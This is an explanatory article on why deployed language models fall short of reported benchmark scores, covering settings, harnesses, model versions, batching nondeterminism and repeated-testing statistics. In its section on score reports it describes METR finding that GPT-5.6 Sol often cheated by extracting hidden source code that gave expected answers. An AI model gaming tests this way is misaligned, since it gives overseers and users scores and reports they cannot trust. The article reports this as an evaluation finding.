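# Why deployed language models can fall short of their reported benchmark scores, and how repeated testing shows it

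## What does a benchmark score say about a deployed model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, such as an answer, a translation or a piece of code. Developers publish their models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the results, and many people choose a model partly by those scores. After deployment, when a company runs the model for customers, some customers get worse results than the published score led them to expect. A model of the usual kind cannot have become worse by learning from its users, because of the way it produces text.

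### From weights to text

Training sets a model's *weights*, a very large set of numbers. When a request comes in, software splits the text into *tokens*, each a word or part of one, and uses the weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it chooses an end marker or the output reaches a length limit. Outsiders can sometimes see part of this calculation. For example, developers can use OpenAI's programming interface (API) to get the probabilities of alternative tokens at each position along with the generated text.

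A setting called *temperature* controls how random each choice of token is. The software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 these become roughly 91%, 7% and 2%, and as T falls towards zero, the first token's probability approaches 100%. At a temperature of zero, the software should therefore always choose the most probable token.

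Nothing in this loop changes the model's weights, so the millionth request uses the same weights as the first. Changing them takes training, a separate process in which a developer scores the model's outputs against some target and adjusts the weights to improve the score. Developers have practical reasons not to do that to a model already in use. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on models that go on learning after release, lists the checks a released model accumulates: a benchmark report, a review by people who try to make it misbehave, integration tests, and increasingly an outside sign-off. These all apply to one exact set of weights, so a developer who changes the weights can no longer rely on the earlier checks.

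### Learning, memory and new versions

Chatbots seem to learn during a conversation. A chatbot will use a name the user mentioned ten messages earlier because the application sends the earlier conversation again with every new message. OpenAI describes each text generation request to its API as "independent and stateless", and even when it stores the conversation for a developer, it bills all the earlier text as input at each turn. The context window limits how much earlier text can be included. It is the maximum number of tokens that one request can use, including output.

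The text in a prompt can substantially change a model's performance. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) explains that models adapt to a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt "without any parameter updates" (parameters are the model's weights), and that material from one task can interfere with another. So a model's performance can get worse during a long conversation even though its weights don't change.

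OpenAI found a large effect of this kind on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The official test program discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Under those conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the same model scored 38.3%. With more of its own earlier text available and nothing else changed, the model got better at learning the games as it played.

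*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests learning in the weights separately from learning in the prompt. In one arm, the researchers train a model on 20 facts, one after another, and then ask about a fact without showing it, so any effect of the training must come from the weights. In the other, they put the fact in the original model's prompt, next to the question. A user who corrects a chatbot is also adding information to the prompt. The correction is lost when the conversation ends, unless the product saves it and pastes it into later prompts.

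What users write can still affect the weights later, if a developer collects conversations, trains on them and releases the result. OpenAI says it does not train on API data without the customer's explicit consent. Such a release is a new *snapshot*, a dated, named version of a model's weights. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits to keeping each model ID tied to one fixed snapshot and giving any updated version a new ID. Its newer IDs leave out the date, but each still refers to a single snapshot. However, short aliases for some of Anthropic's older models point to the newest snapshot, so a program that uses an alias can start getting different weights even if the program itself hasn't changed. Anthropic also warns that the request routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a fixed snapshot can change, which occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour.

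Other companies offer no fixed version. In Apple's *For Model Control & Metadata*, an Apple engineer told a developer that apps cannot stay on one version of the on-device language model, which changes with system updates. Users who suspect that a model has changed are sometimes right, because the same name can refer to a different version after an update.

Using a model and training it are least separate at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle in which they collect billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version of their Composer model, turn the users' reactions into reward signals, adjust all the weights, check the result on test suites and deploy it. One cycle takes about five hours. Users' behaviour changes the weights only through a training run and a release, so no request alters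 the weights that answer it. Anyone testing such a product should record the time, because the version tested in the morning may have been replaced by the evening.

### How evaluators make a score

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four answer options each, is among the simplest benchmarks. The evaluator puts each question into a prompt that asks for one of the options, chooses a temperature and sends the request. A program then extracts the chosen letter from the reply and compares it with the answer key. With n questions and k attempts at each, the score is the number of right answers divided by n × k. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, says evaluators usually repeat benchmarks like this one 8 to 32 times.

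Evaluators can run the same benchmark with different settings. Epoch AI looked at four programs for running GPQA-Diamond and found four different prompt templates and default temperatures that included 0, 0.5 and 1. When Epoch AI tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, though the benchmark has so few questions that chance could account for the whole range.

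Scoring methods also vary. A coding benchmark can run the model's code against a test suite, while other benchmarks use a second language model as the grader, and the choice of grader can change the score. Evaluators must also decide how to count failed requests. When Epoch AI compared companies running the same models, it retried failed requests up to three times and marked those that still failed as wrong. For the scores on its public benchmarking page, it normally resolves such errors first. Both rules are defensible, but they can produce different scores for the same service. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the US standards institute NIST kept open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices in this area as "only beginning to emerge".

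These choices matter more when a task takes many steps. The model then works inside a *harness*, a program that gives it instructions, tools and memory. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

*Reasoning effort*, a setting for how much reasoning a model may do before it answers, can matter as much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers six effort levels in each of two harnesses. In the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, the score ran from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. With the reasoning setting at "none", it was 35.2%, higher than at low effort, so more effort does not always help. In the second harness, which preserved the model's reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations, the score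 was at least 96.7% at every effort level and reached 99.9% at high effort. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now publishes results from both. It uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the other to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

All twelve of those scores are for GPT-6 Astra, so a score must depend on both the weights and the *configuration*, meaning everything else that affects the result: the prompt, the temperature and other sampling settings, the reasoning effort, the harness, the scoring rule and the serving software. *Serving software* means the programs that load the weights, group requests, compute probabilities and choose tokens.

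The score also depends on who runs that software. A *provider* is a company that runs a model and sells access to it, whether or not it trained the model, and an *endpoint* is one provider's API address for one model. Anyone with enough hardware can run a model whose weights are public, so a popular one may have many endpoints. Epoch AI found that scores differed between providers for every such model it tested.

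### The gap

The *reported score* is the benchmark result that a developer or evaluator has published for a model. The *observed score* is the result someone gets by testing the deployed model. The *gap* is the reported score minus the observed score, so a positive gap means the deployed model did worse than reported.

A deployed model can score below a reported benchmark result even when the service is working as designed. Anthropic sells one set of weights under two names, Claude Mythos for vetted organisations and Claude Fable, with stronger safeguards, for everyone else. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, Mythos 5 scores 88.0% and Fable 5 scores 84.3% (R&D World, 2026). Fable scores lower because its safety classifier sometimes interrupts a task and hands it to an older model, Opus 4.8. A Fable customer who had seen only the Mythos figure would therefore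 find a gap of 3.7 points.

People who complain of a gap may be asking whether the same benchmark, rerun on the deployed model, gives the reported score. It often does. Epoch AI found that developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond match those from independent runs. The comparison is fair only if the weights are the same, which takes some checking. For example, METR (2026), an outside evaluator, published its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the day Anthropic announced the model, but they date from September 23 and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early".

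Users may also want to know whether a benchmark score predicts success on their own tasks, and getting the same score on a rerun does not settle that. A model can score 84% on science questions every week and still be poor at drafting a particular firm's contracts. Statisticians distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider pool of questions they represent. In a report covering 22 models and three benchmarks, NIST estimates the second, which it calls generalized accuracy. Evaluators tend to conflate the two, as Future Ethics notes in a summary of the report. A user's own requests may lie outside even the wider pool.

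A gap, in either sense, can come from different settings, faults in the software or hardware that runs the model, changes to the product around it, tasks unlike those in the benchmark, or chance in a small test. Several of these can contribute at once, and the size of the gap does not show how much of it each one caused.

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. A developer reports 84% for a model at maximum reasoning effort. Top settings are common in published comparisons; the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), for instance, takes rival models "at their top effort settings". At the default effort the invented model scores 78%. Suppose also that 5% of requests, at random, reach a faulty server on which accuracy is only 40%. The expected score at default effort is then

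0.95 × 78 + 0.05 × 40 = 76.1%.

The expected gap is 7.9 points, of which 6 come from the effort setting and 1.9 from the faulty server. The user can remove the 6-point loss by changing the setting. The server problem is a real fault that only the provider can repair, and it is much harder to detect. In a test of 200 requests, about ten would reach the bad server, adding around four wrong answers to the 44 or so expected from a healthy service. A user who repeated a failed request would reach a healthy server 19 times out of 20.

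The result of a 200-request test can vary by chance by about 6 points either way. If a tester observes 76%, the true figure probably lies between 70% and 82%. That range excludes the reported 84%, so the tester has good evidence of a gap, but it includes 78%, so the tester has no grounds for telling the provider that a server is faulty.

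## Was the reported score obtained with the settings users get?

Published scores often come from settings that ordinary users don't have or don't choose, and the effect can be very large. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at low reasoning effort, the model scored 17.5% in one harness and 98.0% in another. Most settings matter much less, and some hardly matter at all, so explaining a gap requires a rough idea of how large each effect can be.

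### Prompts and reasoning effort

On a simple multiple-choice test, the wording of the prompt probably makes little difference to a modern reasoning model. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss's scores on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%, but the spread was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied by about as much.

Evaluators vary the wording of their prompts a lot. OpenAI's simple-evals program tells the model to end with a line in a fixed format, while the program for gpt-oss just asks for the letter of the chosen option. simple-evals also adds a system message, a standing instruction before the question, that depends on the model: several older GPT models get one line, two Claude models get a long text, and reasoning models get nothing. Epoch AI notes that wording had larger effects on earlier models but can still have large effects on tasks with many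 steps.

Reasoning effort matters more, and developers may choose it for reasons that have little to do with ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August update to the models in ChatGPT, states that OpenAI runs capability tests at maximum effort, to find an upper bound, and safety tests at the lowest effort it deploys, because that covers the vast majority of use. Both choices make sense for a safety assessment. When testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon, underestimating its ability is worse than overestimating it.

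The capability figure is therefore an upper limit for ordinary users. This update added an effort slider for paying ChatGPT users, and someone who leaves it near the bottom has no reason to expect the maximum-effort score.

The safety figure was measured at an effort level closer to ordinary use, but the test conditions still differ. OpenAI builds these tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, and runs them without the product's system-level safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 0.959 on violent wrongdoing means that it failed on about 4% of these deliberately difficult prompts, which is not an estimate of how often such conversations go wrong in ChatGPT.

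OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published at the model's launch in July 2026, shows performance as a curve across effort levels instead of a single score. This is more useful to customers because they can look up the level they use.

Lower reasoning effort doesn't always save money. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra cost $26,098 to run at maximum effort. With reasoning set to "none", it cost $49,791, nearly twice as much, and got a little over half the score.

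### The number of attempts

If an evaluator runs each question several times and averages the results, the score still estimates how often one attempt succeeds. That is the right figure for a user who asks once. Other scores count a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. When each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

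A model that solves a task half the time will therefore solve it within four attempts about 94% of the time.

The developer Simon Willison reports that one of GPT-6 Astra's launch scores was 99.2% "within four attempts" on the binary reverse engineering tasks in SRE-Bench, where the model has to work out what a compiled program does. The single-attempt rate could be much lower. If all the tasks were equally hard, the chance of failing a single attempt would be the fourth root of 0.008, or about 0.30, so one attempt would succeed about 70% of the time. If Astra always solved 99.2% of the tasks and never solved the rest, the single-attempt rate would also be 99.2%. Any other mix of easy and hard tasks gives a rate between these two.

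Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer with a good test suite can run four attempts and keep the one that passes, but someone who asks for a legal opinion four times has no comparable way to check which answer is right.

An evaluator can choose among several attempts without an answer key by taking the model's most common answer. Suppose the model makes five independent attempts at a question it gets right 70% of the time. At least three will be right about 84% of the time, so voting raises its success rate. If it gets a question right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers all agree, voting lowers its success rate to about 32%. The reported score is for the voting system, and a user who sends one request gets a single attempt unless the product runs a vote internally.

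### Tools, harnesses and interfaces

Tools can change what a benchmark measures. ARC Prize leaves them off unless the published configuration includes them, and it keeps web search off because searches could leak its unpublished tasks. Epoch AI notes that an agent with search may also find a copy of the test online.

ARC Prize made an exception for GPT-6 Astra, which it also tested in a harness called PRO-LONG that let the model run its own code. Astra wrote new software for each game, including programs to read the board, search for moves and make plans. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare it directly with the results of its human players, who had no code interpreter.

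The harness affects scores even when every harness includes tools, as the SWE-bench Verified results for GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking showed. Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually good enough for comparing models, but says measuring a model's best performance requires a leading product such as Claude Code. A harness customised for one model may fit the benchmark too closely, and makes it harder to compare that model with others.

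The programming interface can also affect a model's score. Many services accept requests in the format of OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, which makes it easy to test many models with one program. Epoch AI relays two developers' figures for how much using this format can lower scores. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer Responses API. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the Chat Completions format on tau-bench, where the model deals with a simulated customer. Both companies wanted customers to adopt the interfaces they were testing, so an independent test might find smaller differences.

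An interface can have such effects because it helps determine what the model sees on its next turn. If the interface leaves the model's earlier reasoning out of the next request, the model has to start its reasoning again.

### The ARC-AGI-3 dispute

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed publicly about this question in July 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of puzzle games. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a score of 38% doesn't mean that the model finished 38% of the games. OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

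GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8%, and GPT-5.5's was 0.4%. OpenAI found Sol's low score hard to reconcile with its success at other games, such as *Pokémon FireRed*, and examined the model's attempts. Sol spent a long time on each move and made little progress. OpenAI traced much of the problem to the official harness, which discarded reasoning and old messages.

Sol's context kept its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI's *retained reasoning* setting keeps that reasoning in the conversation. With the setting on, Sol spent less time reasoning before each move and followed more coherent strategies.

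Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, Sol also began to lose its early observations. Its context window was nearly full for much of each game, which can slightly impair performance. *Compaction* replaces a long history with a summary, which can preserve the model's findings in less space.

The two settings together raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI reports only their combined effect, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Its version also set the window at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. OpenAI says this made little difference, because almost all the text is game grids in which each character is about one token.

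The 7.8% doesn't belong in that comparison because ARC Prize's official scores come from a semi-private set of games, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the companies whose models it tests. It expects models to do better on these than on the public games, which are harder. Sol did worse on them, though chance may be part of the reason because each score comes from a single run. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The 30.2% is an official score, so the two models were tested with different harnesses and games, and the figures are weak evidence about which is better.

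ARC Prize argued that giving every model the same minimal interface makes comparisons fairer and keeps human ingenuity out of the score. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote that harness had in effect solved part of the puzzle for the model.

OpenAI argued that a test should use the settings people use. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and to continue from summaries, and ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, run them that way. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but its argument is strong. The Duke result doesn't weaken this argument, because neither setting contains knowledge of the games.

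François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, largely accepted this. In a statement added to The Decoder's article, he said that harnesses made for the benchmark remain off limits, but general settings available to every API customer are acceptable. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers raises "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost.

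ARC Prize then began publishing scores from both kinds of harness, and it calls the one with the developer's own features the Provider Adapter. The difference was still large at the end of 2026, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported for two newer models:

| Model | Generic harness | With the developer's context features | Games | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | Public | OpenAI |
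| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% | Semi-private | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Official results | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Official results | Faisal |

The harness can change which model ranks first. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, with 81.2%. But ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with the adapter, behind GPT-6.2 at 100.00%.

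Which column better reflects the score a customer would get depends on the software they use. ChatGPT and Codex retain the model's reasoning and use compaction, so the higher score is closer to what their users get. A company that has written its own agent program around an older interface may be discarding the model's reasoning without knowing it. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. Anyone who reran the test in the standard harness would get a score at least 37 points lower, but could close nearly all of that gap by changing how the program handles the conversation.

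### When the tested model was not the released one

If the developer tested different weights than the ones users get, users can't reproduce the score by changing settings. Two well-known cases date from 2025, and both involve models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and ARC Prize tested a preview of it on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark of grid puzzles. The preview scored 75.7% within the benchmark's spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and an ARC Prize analysis published on April 22 reported that the released model scored 53% at medium effort. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that this was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every compute setting on sale was smaller than those tested in December. Customers therefore got different weights and less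 computing power, and the scores don't show how much each change affected the result.

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in the same month. It advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The rating put Maverick second on the leaderboard. Meta's announcement said that an "experimental chat version" had earned it, but this was not the version people could download. LMArena later added the released model, which ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the tested model had been customised to appeal to human voters.

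A milder version of the problem arose with GPT-5.6 in August 2026. OpenAI put an updated Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex and ChatGPT Work, so for a time two sets of weights shared one name. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical tasks for clinicians, OpenAI reported 60.5 for the July version and 54.0 for the August one. The update may not explain the whole 6.5-point drop, because the effort level may also have differed. Still, a clinician who had read July's score and then opened ChatGPT in August would have been using a model with a lower reported score.

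Outside evaluators sometimes deliberately test an unreleased version. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. Testing such a version can show what a model could do without restrictions. But customers can't buy it, and its score may be higher than they can get if the safeguards interrupt legitimate work.

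### What a score report has to state

METR's results for Sol also show why a report needs to explain its scoring rule. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's usual rule counts cheating as failure and gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours. The horizon is 71 hours if the cheating attempts are left out, and above 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, but a reader who saw only one of them, without its scoring rule, could be wrong by a factor of more than 20.

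Less dramatic scoring rules also affect reported scores. OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points from a HealthBench Professional score for every 500 characters by which the average answer exceeds 2,000. GPT-5.1's answers averaged 4,863 characters, so this adjustment lowered its score from 48.0 to 39.6. An outsider who reran the test without it would get a score more than 8 points higher than reported.

For an outsider to repeat a test, the report has to give:

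- the exact model ID or snapshot, the date, the provider, whether customers can get the same version, and which safeguards were on;
- the benchmark version and the tasks included (OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini, and 70% on 477 problems becomes 66.8% if the missing ones count as failures);
- the full prompt, including any system message, and the temperature and other sampling settings;
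- the reasoning effort and the limit on output length;
- the harness and its version, the tools it offers, the interface it uses, and what it does with old reasoning and old messages;
- the number of attempts at each task, how the evaluator chose or combined them, and how many complete runs went into the score;
- the scoring rule, including any grading model and the treatment of failed requests and cheating;
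- any limit on time or money, and what the run cost.

ARC Prize publishes much of this information. Its testing programs are open source, and each model has a configuration file with its name, effort levels and token limits. For ARC-AGI-3, it also provides public replays of models' moves. However, its tests don't always follow its written policy. The policy caps each run at $10,000, but each of the twelve GPT-6 Astra results cost more than $17,000.

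Even when every setting is disclosed, an outsider can't exactly repeat an official ARC-AGI-3 score, because the semi-private games have to stay unpublished to remain a fair test. The public games are the closest substitute. When ARC Prize verifies outside submissions, it accepts a difference of up to 15 points between the two sets and expects the public score to be lower. A customer who runs the public games with the right settings and scores 10 points below the leaderboard therefore doesn't yet have evidence that anything is wrong with the deployed model.

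## Why does the same model answer the same request differently?

Even when a customer matches every setting behind a reported score, the model may answer a question correctly on Monday and incorrectly on Tuesday. Engineers use the term *nondeterminism* when the same request produces different outputs under the same settings. Most services deliberately choose tokens partly at random. The arithmetic behind the token probabilities also varies slightly between requests, so answers can differ even at a temperature of zero.

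### Random choice of tokens

In the earlier example, where three possible tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, two identical requests will produce the same token only 54% of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). Since each token affects the ones after it, one different token can change the rest of the answer.

Lowering the temperature removes most, but not all, of this variation. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), about 99% of repeated runs of GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, produced a distinct output at a temperature of 0.7, compared with about 24% at a temperature of zero.

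Customers can't always set the temperature, either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on an economics exam, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 family doesn't support the setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it, according to DeepSeek's documentation. A tester who asks for a temperature of zero may get ordinary random sampling without any error message.

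### How rounding changes an answer

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so they have to round, and the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 10.0 and four copies of 0.04. If it starts from 10.0, the first addition gives 10.04, which it rounds back to 10.0. The same thing happens with each of the other copies, so the total is 10.0. If it adds the four small numbers first, it gets 0.16, and adding 10.0 gives 10.16, which it rounds to 10.2.

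Suppose that this total is a model's score for token A, and that token B has a score of 10.1. The software turns scores into probabilities, and a higher score gives a higher probability. At a temperature of zero, it chooses the most probable token, which is B if the total for A comes out as 10.0 and A if it comes out as 10.2. The weights and the prompt are the same in both cases.

Real software usually adds with more digits than this, so the discrepancies are much smaller, and they change the chosen token only when two tokens are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on four small open-weight models by running the same questions alongside different sets of other questions. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 changed much less. A model that gives one token a probability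 close to 1 at every step will therefore usually give the same answer again. Near-ties are still common enough that *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses them to detect when a provider has changed a model.

### Why the order of addition changes

A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order always gets the same total, rounding included. The operations that normally produce a model's text don't depend on which core of a graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, argues that a popular explanation for the variation, that a GPU's many cores work at once and finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. Its example repeats one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and gets exactly the same result every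 time.

The server handles requests together in groups called *batches*, and batch sizes vary. With a large batch, each core can add up the numbers for one request from start to finish. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one request's sum among several cores and then combine their partial totals. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition.

The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. If the same set of requests arrived again, the server would produce identical outputs, but a customer controls only one of those requests and can't see the others. The other requests affect only how the software groups the additions, and their content doesn't enter the answer.

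Servers often save their work on text they have already processed. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) show in *Detent* that reusing this work can regroup the sums, as a change in batch size can. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of GPUs also affect the output. It finds the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought and sometimes a different answer.

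Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open-weight Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, at a temperature of zero, and received 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, but the rest of the response could then differ.

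Two answers to the same request typically seem to match at first and then diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on a small Llama model, then again on a server receiving six requests per second. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, they usually had almost no tokens in common at the same positions.

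### The fix and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab proposed making the calculations *batch-invariant*, meaning that the software adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the software ran more slowly. A test workload on a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds with an improved version.

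The two best-known open-source serving programs soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang that same month, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar mode, still labeled beta. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes building batch-invariant calculations into the model's software from the start and reports minimal overhead.

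Deterministic modes still slow the general-purpose programs substantially. Gond and colleagues tested SGLang with 11 requests running at once, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Deterministic mode slowed all 11 and cut the server's output from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token in deterministic mode as with standard settings, although the largest slowdowns came from overloaded servers with growing queues.

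Newer methods slow the model down much less. Detent, the system Xin and colleagues built, fixes only the few choices through which the batch affects the arithmetic, and takes 4% to 17% longer than the standard software. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant instead and adds 5% to 7%. If providers adopt methods like these, repeatable answers at a temperature of zero could become common. But even Detent guarantees identical outputs only within one deployment, so a customer who switches provider may still see differences.

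### How much the scores move

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) carried out the best-known study of the effect on benchmark scores, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, and Mixtral-8x7B through hosted APIs. They ran each model ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tests, with and without worked examples in the prompt. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed, which should make any random choices repeatable.

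On some tests, a model's best run scored 5 to 15 points higher than its worst. When the researchers ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs, without the usual methods for speeding up a busy server, it gave the same answers every time. That fits the batching explanation, though they could only speculate about what the hosted services were doing.

The study is also widely known for a "gap of up to 70%" between best and worst possible performance. The "best possible" score counts a question as correct if the model got it right in *any* of the ten runs, and the "worst possible" score counts it only if the model got it right in *all* ten. The gap is easy to mistake for a difference between the scores of two runs. The extreme case was Mixtral on 100 college mathematics questions. It got 75 right at least once but only 3 right every time, while its median run scored 31.5%. At one point, the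 paper confusingly describes this 72-point gap as the difference between the maximum and minimum accuracy.

Still, the figure shows that Mixtral's answers to most of these questions were close to guesses. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, did much better on an easy navigation test, where its best and worst possible scores were 98.8% and 98.4%. Across the tests, models were less consistent when their answers were longer, which makes sense because a longer answer has more places where a near-tie can go the other way.

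All five models are now old, and measurements published in 2026 suggest that newer models' scores vary much less. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to a Qwen3 model at a temperature of zero, under three different server loads. The load changed the text of the response on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. Accuracy was 93.7%, 93.9% and 94.0%, a range of four problems.

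Random sampling seems to have similarly small effects on average scores. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran each task five times. It took the same sequence of actions in all five runs at a temperature of zero, and an average of 1.7 different sequences per task at 0.7. Its accuracy was 85% at both settings, but the test used only 20 questions and could have missed a modest difference. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation with about 600 items in each part, compared a temperature of zero with the default for two models. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.7 points higher on grammar and 0.5 points higher on translation at the default, but these differences could be due to chance. For GPT-5.4, both differences were 0.3 points or less, but that comparison means little if the service ignored the temperature setting.

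### Why one bad answer doesn't show a gap

Rounding doesn't systematically favor wrong answers. When a right and a wrong answer are nearly tied, a small change can switch the model from either one to the other. Over many questions, the gains and losses largely cancel out, which is how 33 of the Qwen3 model's answers could change while its score hardly moved. Random sampling can lower accuracy at high temperatures because it makes improbable tokens more likely to be chosen. But if the evaluator sampled at the same temperature, the reported score already includes those errors.

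A single bad answer is therefore weak evidence that a deployed model is worse than reported. A model with a true score of 84% gets about one question in six wrong, so someone who asks it ten such questions has about an 83% chance of seeing at least one error, even if the service is working perfectly. Getting the right answer on a second try doesn't show that the service was faulty on the first. Some faults in serving software do lower the average score, but a user has to collect enough answers to tell them apart from ordinary variation.

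### What an average hides

Two models with the same average score can differ greatly in how dependable they are. Suppose both average 80%. If one has an 80% chance of success on every question, its chance of answering the same question correctly five times in a row is only about 33% (0.8^5). If the other always succeeds on the same 80% of the questions and always fails on the rest, it will be right all five times on 80% of the questions.

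If a model answers question i correctly with probability p_i, and its attempts are independent, the expected share of questions it answers correctly on all k tries is the average of p_i^k over the questions. For a model with average score p, this share can be as low as p^k, when every question is equally hard for it, or as high as p, when it gets each question either always right or always wrong. A normal benchmark score doesn't show where in that range a model falls.

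If the user can recognise a right answer, retrying almost always works with the inconsistent model, which has a 99.97% chance of at least one success in five attempts. Retrying never helps with the consistent model, but a company that wants to automate a task can find out which requests that model handles and rely on it for those.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, measures this kind of dependability directly. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill but change details such as names, layout or the order of clauses.

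The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, at the provider's default sampling settings. They then calculated the chance that four of the six answers, picked at random, would all be correct. If a model got a question right five times out of six, its single-try score on that question is 83%. Only five of the 15 ways to choose four answers from the six leave out the wrong one, so its four-try score is 33%.

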